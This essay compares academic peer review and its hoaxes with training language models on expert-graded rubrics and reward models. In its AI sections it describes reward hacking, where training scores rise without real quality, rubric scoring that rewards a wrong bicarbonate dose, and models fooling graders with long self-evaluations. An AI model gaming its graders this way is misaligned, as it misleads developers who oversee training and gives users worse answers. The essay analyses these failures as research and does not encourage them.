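# What academic peer review shows about optimizing against expert judges

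## How peer review and training on expert grades work

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Specialists in the subject read a submitted paper and advise an editor, who accepts or rejects it. Companies that build AI models now use a related procedure in training. Physicians, lawyers and scientists grade a model's answers, or write down what a good answer should contain, and training then makes highly graded answers more common. Both procedures depend on an expert judge, a specialist whose verdict brings acceptance or reward, and in both the work can change to suit the judge's taste. Peer review is much older, and its failures have left a long public record, so it is a reasonable place to look for the errors that survive when producers shape their work to please experts.

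### From submission to publication

Authors send a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor screens it and may reject it immediately if the topic does not fit the journal or the work looks weak. Otherwise the editor invites referees, usually two to four researchers in the same field, whom journals seldom pay. After the referees return their reports, the editor accepts the paper, rejects it or sends it back to its authors for revision, according to *Global State Of Peer Review 2018*, a report from Publons, a company that keeps records of reviewing. During the twentieth century, most fields settled on "single-blind" review, in which referees know who wrote the paper but authors do not know who refereed it.

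Refereeing takes little time compared with research. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey on the cost of reviewing, the median time was four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. According to SciPinion's *SciPoll insights the current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of reviewers typically spend two to four hours on a paper, 31% spend four to eight, and 7% spend more than sixteen on some papers. The London School of Economics' blog (LSE, 2018) gave a world total of about 68.5 million hours a year for three million published articles. That is roughly 23 hours per published article, including time spent on papers that journals rejected. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike estimated that a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes its authors more than 1,000 hours to produce and four reviewers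 about 12 hours in total to review. Researchers dispute, though, whether evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.

A referee reads the manuscript, including its figures, tables and any supplementary files, but does not usually see the laboratory notebooks, the failed experiments, or the analyses that the authors ran but left out. Referees hardly ever repeat the work. Some journals require authors to deposit their data and code, but a referee with four hours to spare will rarely rerun the analysis.

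The authors receive the referees' comments in writing and answer them point by point. They may fix the underlying problem, or they may only rewrite the passage that drew the objection. Both are examples of adaptation, a change in what authors or models produce in response to what judges rejected. A rejected paper can go to another journal, whose editor often doesn't know about the earlier rejection. Some schemes let authors take their reviews with them, including Review Commons, which Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025) describes. The same report gives 163 to 199 days for review at a traditional journal, so a paper gets a handful of attempts at most.

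### From an expert's grade to a trained model

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, because it picks each word partly at random. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and a grader scores them. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, software can score answers by checking the result. Medical advice has no such checker, so the score has to come from expert judgment in some form.

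Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from their training data in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic, and the task is to calculate how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient.

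Developers can have physicians read pairs of answers to such questions and mark the better one. They then fit a reward model, a second neural network that assigns a number r to any answer. The probability that an expert prefers answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and developers adjust the network until these probabilities match the experts' choices as closely as possible. The network can then score answers that no expert has read.

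The alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a grader checks an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubrics attractive mainly because people can inspect them, whereas a single number from a reward model doesn't show why an answer did well. The term "expert-graded reward" covers any training signal that comes from experts' scores, from a model fitted to those scores, or from checklists that experts wrote.

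*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete version of the process, with 111 physicians and 7,034 medical questions from real users. Three physicians compared two answers to each question. They agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then drafted a rubric for each question. One physician corrected the draft and a second audited the corrections, for up to three rounds, until both were satisfied. This work took 632 hours, a little over five minutes per question. The physicians took no part in the training itself, during which another AI model applied the rubrics. In an earlier trial, that model had matched the reference grader's verdicts 87.6% of the time.

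Other developers remove the experts earlier, when the rubrics are written. Because physicians' rubrics are costly, *ConRub-Med* (2026) replaces them with criteria that three different AI models propose independently, and keeps only those that all three support. Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write rubrics from reference answers. On HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written grading criteria, a model trained on these rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for AI-written rubrics made without reference answers. An AI can evidently write a usable rubric, but it writes a better one when given a good reference answer.

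The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. Two are essential, with a weight of 1.0 each: using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Three are important, at 0.7 each: explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction, showing the calculation down to the adjusted dose, and using the patient's own values. An optional remark on what the base deficit means is worth 0.3. Avoiding the "pitfall" of failing to warn about rapid overcorrection when giving the full amount is worth 0.9. In the simplest scheme, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of 5.3.

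Suppose one answer quotes the patient's values, explains the base deficit, applies the formula, warns about overcorrection and then recommends the full 780 mEq. It earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.9 points, a score of 0.55. A two-line answer that recommends 150 mEq, because a full correction would be risky, earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 points, or 0.49, so the answer with the wrong dose scores higher. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when they gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single mark, which leaves the weighing to the grader. But simple addition is common, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents the same trade-off in a trained model. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One of them was that the advice to see a doctor should not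 be buried in text.

The scores then change the model. In the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, the model writes 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If the 16 answers to the bicarbonate question averaged 0.52, the update would favor the answer with the wrong dose over the short correct one.

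In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model that was given only the questions, not the rubric used to grade its answers. Training could still teach it what the grader rewards, because it produced 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical questions in each of five passes, or about a million graded answers in roughly a day and a half. To check whether the answers had improved, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger AI models regrade them. The training score is the grade that training raises, and the reference score is a separate, more trusted grade, such as the one from this panel. Reward hacking means raising the training score without raising the quality it was meant to measure, and the usual sign of it is a growing gap between the two scores.

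Experts now do this work on a large scale. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries has reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI presents these mainly as a way to measure its models, so it is unclear from the figure how much of the feedback is used directly in training. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), the startup Mercor has found part-time work for tens of thousands of professionals, who produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor says it pays experts $4 million a day.

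### The two processes side by side

| | Peer review | Training on expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The authors of a paper | A language model |
| Judge | An editor and two to four referees | Experts at the outset, then a reward model or AI grader that applies their standard |
| What the judge sees | The manuscript and supplementary files; seldom raw data or discarded analyses | The question, the answer and often a rubric; often not how the model arrived at the answer |
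| Feedback | Written comments and a decision, after weeks or months | A score, almost at once |
| Number of attempts | A few journals per paper | Often 8 or 16 answers per question on each pass, up to about a million in a run |
| Penalty if caught | Rejection; for fraud, retraction and damage to a career | A lower score for that answer |

Cost explains much of the difference in the number of attempts. *Scientific sinkhole* values the time for one first review at $179 in wages. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that all the AI grading for a small training run with expert-curated criteria cost about $12. The run's stated settings imply about 12,800 graded answers, or about a tenth of a cent per answer.

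### Winning approval without being right

A judge may approve a wrong paper or answer because they miss a visible flaw, because the material they receive doesn't show the flaw, or because they are corrupt.

The most familiar of these is oversight, in which judges miss an error. For example, a paper's methods section may plainly describe a statistical test that does not suit the data, and no referee notices. A judge's catch rate for a type of error is the share of those errors the judge notices. If most judges of the same kind have a low catch rate for a type of error, that type is a blind spot, and adding more of those judges helps little. Because authors and models have reason to change whatever judges notice, the errors that remain may be concentrated in blind spots.

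AI graders also miss things. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a grader gives high marks on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training grader had accepted a criterion that all three models on their panel rejected. In the most common pattern, about a third of the cases, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A grader can also miss a flaw because it checks only the points listed in the rubric, even though it has the whole answer. In a sample of 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something and only 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. A false statement that no criterion covers doesn't lower the model's score.

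More attentive judges would catch more of these errors, but not flaws that are absent from the material they review. In p-hacking, researchers try several analyses and report only the one that reaches statistical significance, so reviewers don't see the others. Invented measurements can look just as orderly as real ones. Similarly, a physician who reads "about 150 mEq" in an answer to the bicarbonate question cannot tell whether the model based the figure on this patient's condition or repeated a common one that would be wrong for the next patient. Judges can catch such flaws only if they see more, such as the raw data, the code, a record of the steps or the model's answer for a second patient.

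Corruption differs from both because the flaw may be visible, and the judge may even have noticed it. Some authors have reviewed their own papers by suggesting referees whose e-mail addresses they controlled, and groups of researchers have traded favorable reports. An AI grader has no career or friendships for an author to exploit, but the text it reads can manipulate it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues in which models in training fooled the grader into passing their answers by adding long self-evaluations.

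## What expert reviewers catch, miss and reward in controlled tests

A journal cannot tell from its own files what share of errors its referees catch, because nobody knows how many errors the manuscripts contained. Researchers therefore plant errors in a paper before sending it to referees, then count how many of them each report mentions. Other experiments keep the science the same and vary something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the author's name.

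### The BMJ trial

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the BMJ, a general medical journal. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested several hundred of its reviewers on three doctored papers. Each paper had already been published and reported a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The trials compared ways of organizing clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper, enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection.

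Of the 1,256 reviewers considered, 607 agreed to take part (the researchers' first report gives 609), and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. Everyone reviewed the first paper without training. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received exercises to do at home, and a control group got nothing. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. Two researchers who did not know each reviewer's group counted the planted errors mentioned in each review.

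Reviewers missed most of the major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29%, 30% and 33%. They caught a smaller share of the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals.

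Reviewers differed a good deal. Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of the three averages. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled than others, or tried harder, or kept reading longer after making up their minds.

Two earlier tests produced similar catch rates. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the BMJ had already accepted, and the 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned two on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no real difference. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The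 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. Two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

### Verdicts and error counts

Most of the BMJ reviewers correctly recommended rejecting the first paper, even though they found fewer than a third of its major errors. Among those who went on to review a second paper, 70% had recommended rejection, compared with 58% of those who dropped out.

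One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to keep looking. A participant in the BMJ's eight-error test described stopping early in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more. The researchers would have scored that report at most three out of eight. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing may have happened in their trial, so the true catch rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

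That explanation is incomplete, because reviewers who did not reject the paper had no such reason to stop. In the test by Baxt and colleagues, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

The high rejection rates also depend on how bad the papers were. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others, they have about a 5% chance of missing all nine, but a 71% chance of missing the error in a paper with only one. Planted-error trials use heavily flawed papers because they yield more data per reviewer, but Schroter and colleagues point out that journals get few submissions this poor. The trials' rejection rates are therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a competent paper with one serious mistake.

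### Which errors reviewers find

In all three BMJ papers, reviewers noticed biased randomization more often than any other error. Randomization is biased when something other than chance can influence which treatment a patient gets, for example when staff can predict the next assignment and choose a patient to suit it. Schroter and colleagues found that more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Many reviewers, including some who rejected the paper for other reasons, therefore missed even this error.

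By contrast, Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors in a study's context, meaning how it relates to what people already knew. The difference is probably because finding the two kinds of error takes different work. Courses on clinical trials teach students to check the randomization, and a reviewer can do so by reading a few lines of the methods section. To judge whether a trial was needed, or whether its premise is sound, the reviewer has to know the earlier research and think of comparing the paper with it.

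*Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, a small preliminary study by Arthur, also found that the journal's reviewers dealt well with errors within a study, which ordinary statistical analysis can detect, but were less aware of mistaken assumptions behind it. Reviewers who share an author's assumption have no particular reason to question it.

These differences matter when an editor relies on several reviewers. A second opinion is most valuable when it comes from someone with different knowledge. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing biased randomization and a 10% chance of noticing that the trial rests on a false premise. (The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement.) If they work independently, at least one of them will notice the biased randomization 94% of the time, but the false premise only 27% of the time. Reaching a 90% chance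 of catching the false premise would take 22 such reviewers. Finding one person who knows that part of the literature would take much less effort.

### What training changed

Training helped a little, mostly for a short time. The workshop and the home exercises both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. The averages below come from Schroter and colleagues.

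| | Control group | Home exercises | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Quality of the second review (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

The groups had found similar numbers of errors before the training. On the second paper, reviewers who had done the home exercises found one more major error than the control group, and workshop participants found 0.83 more. On the third paper, these leads shrank to 0.66 and 0.47, and they were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the control group improved more. Practice may explain the improvement, or the third paper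 may have been easier.

Editors who rated the reports saw little difference. The home exercises raised the average rating by 0.29 points, below the 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest change that would matter to an editor. Of the workshop participants who answered a questionnaire, though, 81% expected their reviews to improve.

Training changed reviewers' verdicts for longer than it changed their error detection. About six months after the second paper, 91% of the home-exercise group recommended rejecting the third one, compared with 74% of the control group. However, every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so a stricter reviewer looked like a better one. If the researchers had included some sound papers, they could have checked whether trained reviewers had learned to recognize bad trials or had only become stricter.

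Later reviews of the evidence also found little benefit from efforts to improve reviewing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not improve the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. E-mails reminding reviewers to check reporting guidelines probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods.

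It may be easier to teach reviewers to agree with each other. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomized trial in which even a brief program improved the consistency of grant reviewers' scores. This is a limited gain for error detection, because reviewers who score consistently can all miss the same flaw.

Longer education looks more promising. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, and Schroter and colleagues cite similar research. These findings are observational, so the people who choose such subjects may have been more careful readers to begin with. But the pattern makes sense if detecting errors depends on knowledge built up over years, which a one-day workshop cannot supply.

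### Gaps that remain in real papers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones authors make themselves. Hopewell and colleagues (2014) instead compared successive versions of 93 real trial reports in journals that publish their reviewers' comments. Of these, 38% did not describe how the researchers generated the random sequence of assignments, and 34% did not explain how they chose the number of patients. Reviewers asked for relatively few changes.

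Most of the changes reviewers asked for improved the papers. In 27 cases reviewers got authors to add or clarify details of randomization and blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who is getting which treatment), and in another 27 they got them to tone down their conclusions. But in 15 cases reviewers asked for analyses that the researchers had not planned. Each extra analysis is another opportunity for an effect to appear by chance, so these requests may have made the papers less reliable.

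A comparison on 119 manuscripts from medical journals, including the BMJ, measured how often reviewers complain about things that are already adequate, which Hopewell and colleagues did not. Two specialists in assessing trial reports first decided which items each manuscript reported inadequately. The journals' usual reviewers had flagged 19% of those items overall, but 34% of the inadequate descriptions of the random sequence of assignments, so randomization again attracted more attention than most items.

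The same reviewers also flagged 20% of the items that the manuscripts reported adequately. Averaged over all items, then, a reviewer's comment was no evidence that the item was inadequate. The comparison is partly unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to go through a list, and they could reasonably ask for more detail about an item that met the minimum standard.

Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial checked the same 119 manuscripts using an online checklist, after a short training module. They flagged 84% of the inadequate items and 37% of the adequate ones. They raised more false alarms than the usual reviewers, but their comments did distinguish good reporting from bad. They had less experience than the reviewers they outperformed, so their advantage probably came from having to check every item. A checklist works for missing information, which can be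 listed in advance, but is less likely to help with a false premise that its writers did not think of.

False alarms also affect expert-graded reward. If a grader marks down sound answers as often as flawed ones, the reward doesn't favor the sound ones. How often reviewers catch planted errors is therefore informative only alongside how often they make mistaken complaints, but most planted-error trials report only the catch rate.

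### Results that reviewers want to see

Reviewers find fewer errors in a paper that reports a positive result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a report on a randomized trial and sent one or the other to each of 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals. The methods sections were identical, but the treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher marks, and found more errors in the no-difference version.

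Emerson and colleagues found that 97% of reviewers who read the positive version of a paper recommended publishing it, compared with 80% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers noticed an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

Reviewers seem to search harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, which would mean that catch rates depend on the paper's conclusion as well as on the reviewer's skill. An editor might reasonably prefer to publish a trial of an effective treatment because it may be more useful to readers, and a trial that finds no difference raises a fair question about whether it included enough patients to detect one. But neither argument justifies different marks for the same methods.

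An older experiment suggests that expertise can make this worse. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers were much more critical when the results contradicted their theoretical views. Specialists are more likely than outsiders to hold such views, and they know more objections to raise against a result they dislike. Some suspicion of results that conflict with a well-supported theory is sensible, because they are more likely to be wrong. But the same habit can lead reviewers to miss errors in papers that confirm what they already believe.

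### Equations and famous names

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether mathematics makes research look better to people who cannot follow it. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research each read two abstracts from published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher.

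Unlike participants with degrees in other subjects, those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect. They were not specialists in anthropology or sociology, so they probably knew no more than the others about the research itself, but they were familiar enough with equations not to be impressed by one. The test differed from peer review in that participants read only abstracts and did not answer to an editor. A referee with the whole paper might have looked for the model behind the equation and found that there was none.

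Author names have a large effect on actual referees. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Reviewers saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's name, or no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the associate's. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named the laureate.

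All these referees had the same manuscript. If reading it had been enough to judge its quality, the author's name could not have changed the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. The name does carry some information, since someone with a long record of good work is more likely to have done careful work again, and a referee who cannot check everything in a few hours may rely on that record. The experiment used a single paper, and the gap might be smaller for a paper whose quality was more obvious.

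The result also seems to conflict with the BMJ test, in which hiding authors' names made no real difference. But that test measured the quality of the reviews and the errors reviewers mentioned, and the authors whose names it hid were not famous enough for their identity to serve as a treatment in itself. A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and ordinary differences in reputation may well have much smaller effects.

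### The limits of planted errors

The BMJ reviewers were unpaid and knew they were in a study. Some may have made less effort because no real decision depended on their reviews, and others may have made more because they knew their work would be assessed. A few searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the papers were therefore sound, while others recognized the tampering and looked harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues think these influences were too small to overturn their findings.

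The sample probably favored good reviewers. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. Half of the people the researchers considered did not take part. Judging by the times in the 2016 meta-analysis, reviews took about two hours, half the median that referees report for an ordinary first review. More time might have helped, although training improved reviewers' results on the second paper without leading them to spend longer.

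A larger limitation is that planted-error trials test only errors that researchers thought to plant and that reviewers could in principle find in the text. The trials cannot measure how often reviewers approve invented data or selectively reported analyses, which the manuscript does not reveal. Even if reviewers caught every planted error, many published results could still be false.

The errors in these trials also stayed the same whatever reviewers did. When reviewers complained about the randomization in the first paper, Schroter and colleagues did not fix it in the second. If they had adapted as real authors do, the second paper would have contained fewer of the errors that reviewers usually notice and just as many of the others. Reviewers would then have caught a smaller share of its errors than the 29% to 33% in the BMJ trial, even if their skill had not changed.

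## Hoax papers and learning from reviewers' comments

A hoax paper is one that its authors consider worthless and submit to see whether a journal will publish it. Social scientists were testing journals with flawed papers before the physicist Alan Sokal made the practice famous in 1996, according to al-Gharbi's *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (2018). Unlike the researchers in the BMJ trial, some hoaxers rewrote their papers in response to comments from editors and reviewers. The table lists the best-known hoaxes, starting with the one whose authors adapted least to editors and reviewers.

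| Hoax | Judges | Adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIgen, from 2005 | Conferences and journals in computing | None | Publishers withdrew more than 120 papers |
| Bohannon, 2013 | 304 fee-charging journals | Cosmetic changes on request | 157 accepted, 98 rejected |
| Sokal, 1996 | The editors of one journal | Imitated the field's style, then refused to revise | Published |
| Grievance studies, 2017–2018 | Editors and referees of ranked journals | Followed reviewers' advice, sometimes over several rounds | Of 20 papers, 7 accepted, 6 abandoned, 7 unfinished |

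### Random text and a single flawed template

SCIgen is a program that MIT graduate students wrote in 2005. It assembles grammatical but meaningless computer science papers from stock sentences and random jargon, complete with graphs and references. By 2014 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 of these papers in the collections of two technical publishers, Springer and IEEE, which then withdrew them. A specialist would notice within a page or so that such a paper makes no sense, so probably nobody had read them. Philip Davis and Kent Anderson also submitted a SCIgen paper to an open access journal as a hoax. The publisher told them that the paper had passed peer review and asked for $800, according to Good Authority's *Are open access journals just dumping grounds for garbage*.

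John Bohannon, a journalist writing for Science, ran a more systematic test in 2013. He wrote a template paper about a lichen molecule that slowed the growth of cancer cells. He varied the molecule, the lichen, the type of cancer and the invented African authors, and sent one version to each of 304 publishers of open access journals, which were free to read but charged authors a fee. Every version had the same data and the same flaws. Bohannon claimed in the text that larger doses worked better, but the data showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells also received a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison cells did not.

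When Bohannon published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 had not replied. Only 106 showed any sign of reviewing it, and most of their reviews dealt with layout and language. Reviewers at 36 journals named a scientific problem, but 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway and 20 rejected it, as the tables in Big Think's *Science's Peer Review Sting* show. Another eight journals rejected it after a superficial review. The other 70 rejected it with no visible review, presumably because editors turned it down themselves.

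Reviewers therefore named a scientific problem at 34% of the journals that reviewed the paper. This is a much worse result than the BMJ reviewers' catch rate of about 30%, even though the percentages are similar. Bohannon counted a review if it mentioned any scientific problem, while the BMJ reviewers found between two and three major errors per paper on average.

At the 16 journals that accepted the paper after a critical review, the reviewers had done their job. When a review raised a scientific flaw, Bohannon sent back a version with extra photographs of lichens, better formatting and more detail on methods, but left the flaw in place. The editors, whose journals would earn a fee only if they published the paper, accepted it anyway.

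Many critics objected that Bohannon had not tested subscription journals, according to Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open access publishing*. Bohannon replied in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that he wanted to know how many fee-charging publishers carry out the review they promise. He said he had tested every one he could find with a suitable journal in English, and argued that a researcher does not need to examine horses to learn how many zebras have a disease. His reasoning is sound for the question he was asking, but his results cannot show whether open access journals review papers less carefully than subscription journals do.

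The overall acceptance rate also gives a tiny journal the same weight as a large one. Bohannon conceded that weighting journals by how much they publish might lower the rate. The science blog NeuroDojo (2013) cites an analysis that split the journals by whether they appeared in Journal Citation Reports, an index that assesses journals before listing them. Only 7% of the listed journals accepted the paper, compared with 57% of the others. Inclusion in the Directory of Open Access Journals, which claimed to check quality, was a weaker safeguard. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) notes that 45% of the directory's publishers accepted the paper, compared with 82% of those on a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers.

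### Sokal's imitation

Before submitting anything, Sokal studied how some literary and cultural theorists wrote about science. He then wrote an essay in the same style, full of quotations from them, which claimed that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. The cultural studies journal Social Text published it in 1996, and Sokal revealed the hoax in a magazine soon afterwards.

Social Text did not use peer review. Its editors asked for changes, Sokal refused, and they published the essay anyway, according to the sociologist Lagerspetz (2020). The editors were preparing a special issue on dialogue between the disciplines and wanted a contribution from a respected physicist. Lagerspetz concludes that the case is evidence of a physics professor's authority and has no bearing on peer review. That explanation is plausible, since a Nobel laureate's name influenced referees in finance.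 But with only one essay and one journal, nobody can separate the influence of Sokal's position from that of the style he copied.

### The grievance studies project

James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wanted to discredit a group of fields that includes gender studies, fat studies and critical race theory. They called these fields "grievance studies" because they believed scholars in them put political grievances ahead of truth. Lindsay and Boghossian had published a first hoax in May 2017, but only in a fee-charging journal with lax standards, and they accepted that it proved little about gender studies. For the larger project, the three made it a rule to submit almost exclusively to ranked, peer-reviewed journals, never pay to publish, and admit the hoax if an editor or reviewer asked.

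The hoaxers described two phases of their project in the online magazine Areo. They first wrote obvious hoaxes, which they defined as papers with outrageous claims, amateurish construction or little understanding of the field. Editors sent none of the earliest ones to referees. By November 2017 the hoaxers had concluded that they were wrong to expect leading gender studies journals to publish such papers.

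They then tried to find out what these journals would publish. They still started each paper from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, but now looked for genuine publications in the field to support it. They sought reviewers' comments, followed them, and did more of whatever reviewers said they liked. By their count, the share of their papers that editors sent to referees rose from zero to 94.4%.

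Two papers about academic hoaxes illustrate the change. The first argued that it was wrong to hoax journals that favor social justice but a duty to hoax journals whose findings people use against social justice. The Journal of Gender Studies rejected the paper without review. The second dropped this double standard and argued that hoaxes against social justice scholarship come from ignorance and a wish to preserve privilege. It cited the relevant literature carefully, and the feminist philosophy journal Hypatia accepted it after two rounds of review.

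The project ended early because of a published paper on dog parks, which claimed that owners' reactions to dogs mating revealed their attitudes to rape. In July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks weak scholarship drew attention to it. Journalists found no trace of the paper's supposed author, the journal asked for proof of identity, and the hoaxers confessed. By then, journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers, and the hoaxers had given up on six. Three others were still under review, and the hoaxers had run out of time to revise or resubmit the remaining four, though all seven are often described as under review.

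Lagerspetz counted submissions instead of papers, using the letters and reviews that the hoaxers made public. The hoaxers had made 28 submissions of 19 manuscripts and received 21 final decisions, seven of them positive. One of the seven was for a literary piece that a poetry therapy journal accepted without review. Lindsay later mentioned 48 submissions on Twitter, apparently including early attempts missing from the public files. By that count, 15% of submissions succeeded.

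### What the reviewers taught

Lagerspetz found that 11 manuscripts had received 37 reviews, which averaged 1,037 words and contained 97 suggestions for further reading in total. One manuscript received six reviews before it was accepted, and a reviewer remarked that authors rarely take comments so seriously.

Some reviewers supplied ideas. One reviewer of the hoaxers' paper on straight men and sex toys suggested "transhysteria", which the paper then proposed as a new concept. Other reviewers found weaknesses. For a different hoax paper, four men had supposedly watched 2,328 hours of pornography while repeatedly taking a test of unconscious bias. A reviewer for Porn Studies pointed out that running statistics on four people makes no sense. The second draft largely dropped its argument for overriding the ambiguous statistics but kept the bias test.

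The dog park paper shows how a sensible request can backfire. Reviewers asked for more information about the methods and data, and the next draft described the data collection in more detail. An honest author would answer such a request from their records, while the hoaxers only had to invent more. Either way, the reviewer would get a clearer, more convincing paper. Authors also learn from comments what the reviewer noticed, which helps honest authors fix problems and dishonest ones hide them.

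The hoaxers had been educated in mathematics, philosophy and history, and Lagerspetz argues that their project ended up testing how quickly outsiders can learn to write in a neighboring field when reviewers guide them. The hoaxers learned quickly, and Lagerspetz's full analysis, *“The Grievance Studies Affair” Project* (2020), concludes that the distinction between a hoax and a serious paper gradually became less clear.

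The hoaxers and Lagerspetz agree that the hoax papers blended in with the rest of the literature. The hoaxers take this as evidence that the literature is poor, whereas Lagerspetz takes it as evidence that the papers had become acceptable work. Acceptance by the same journals cannot show who is right. In AI training terms, the hoaxers' training score had risen, and the dispute is over whether a reference score would have risen too. Settling it would require a separate judgment of the papers' quality, preferably from specialists who did not know which papers were hoaxes.

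It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from reviewers' comments. Editors who reject a paper without review seldom explain why in detail, so the hoaxers probably started getting papers to referees more because they gave up on nonsense and read the literature than because of feedback. They published only the final version of each paper, so individual changes are difficult to trace.

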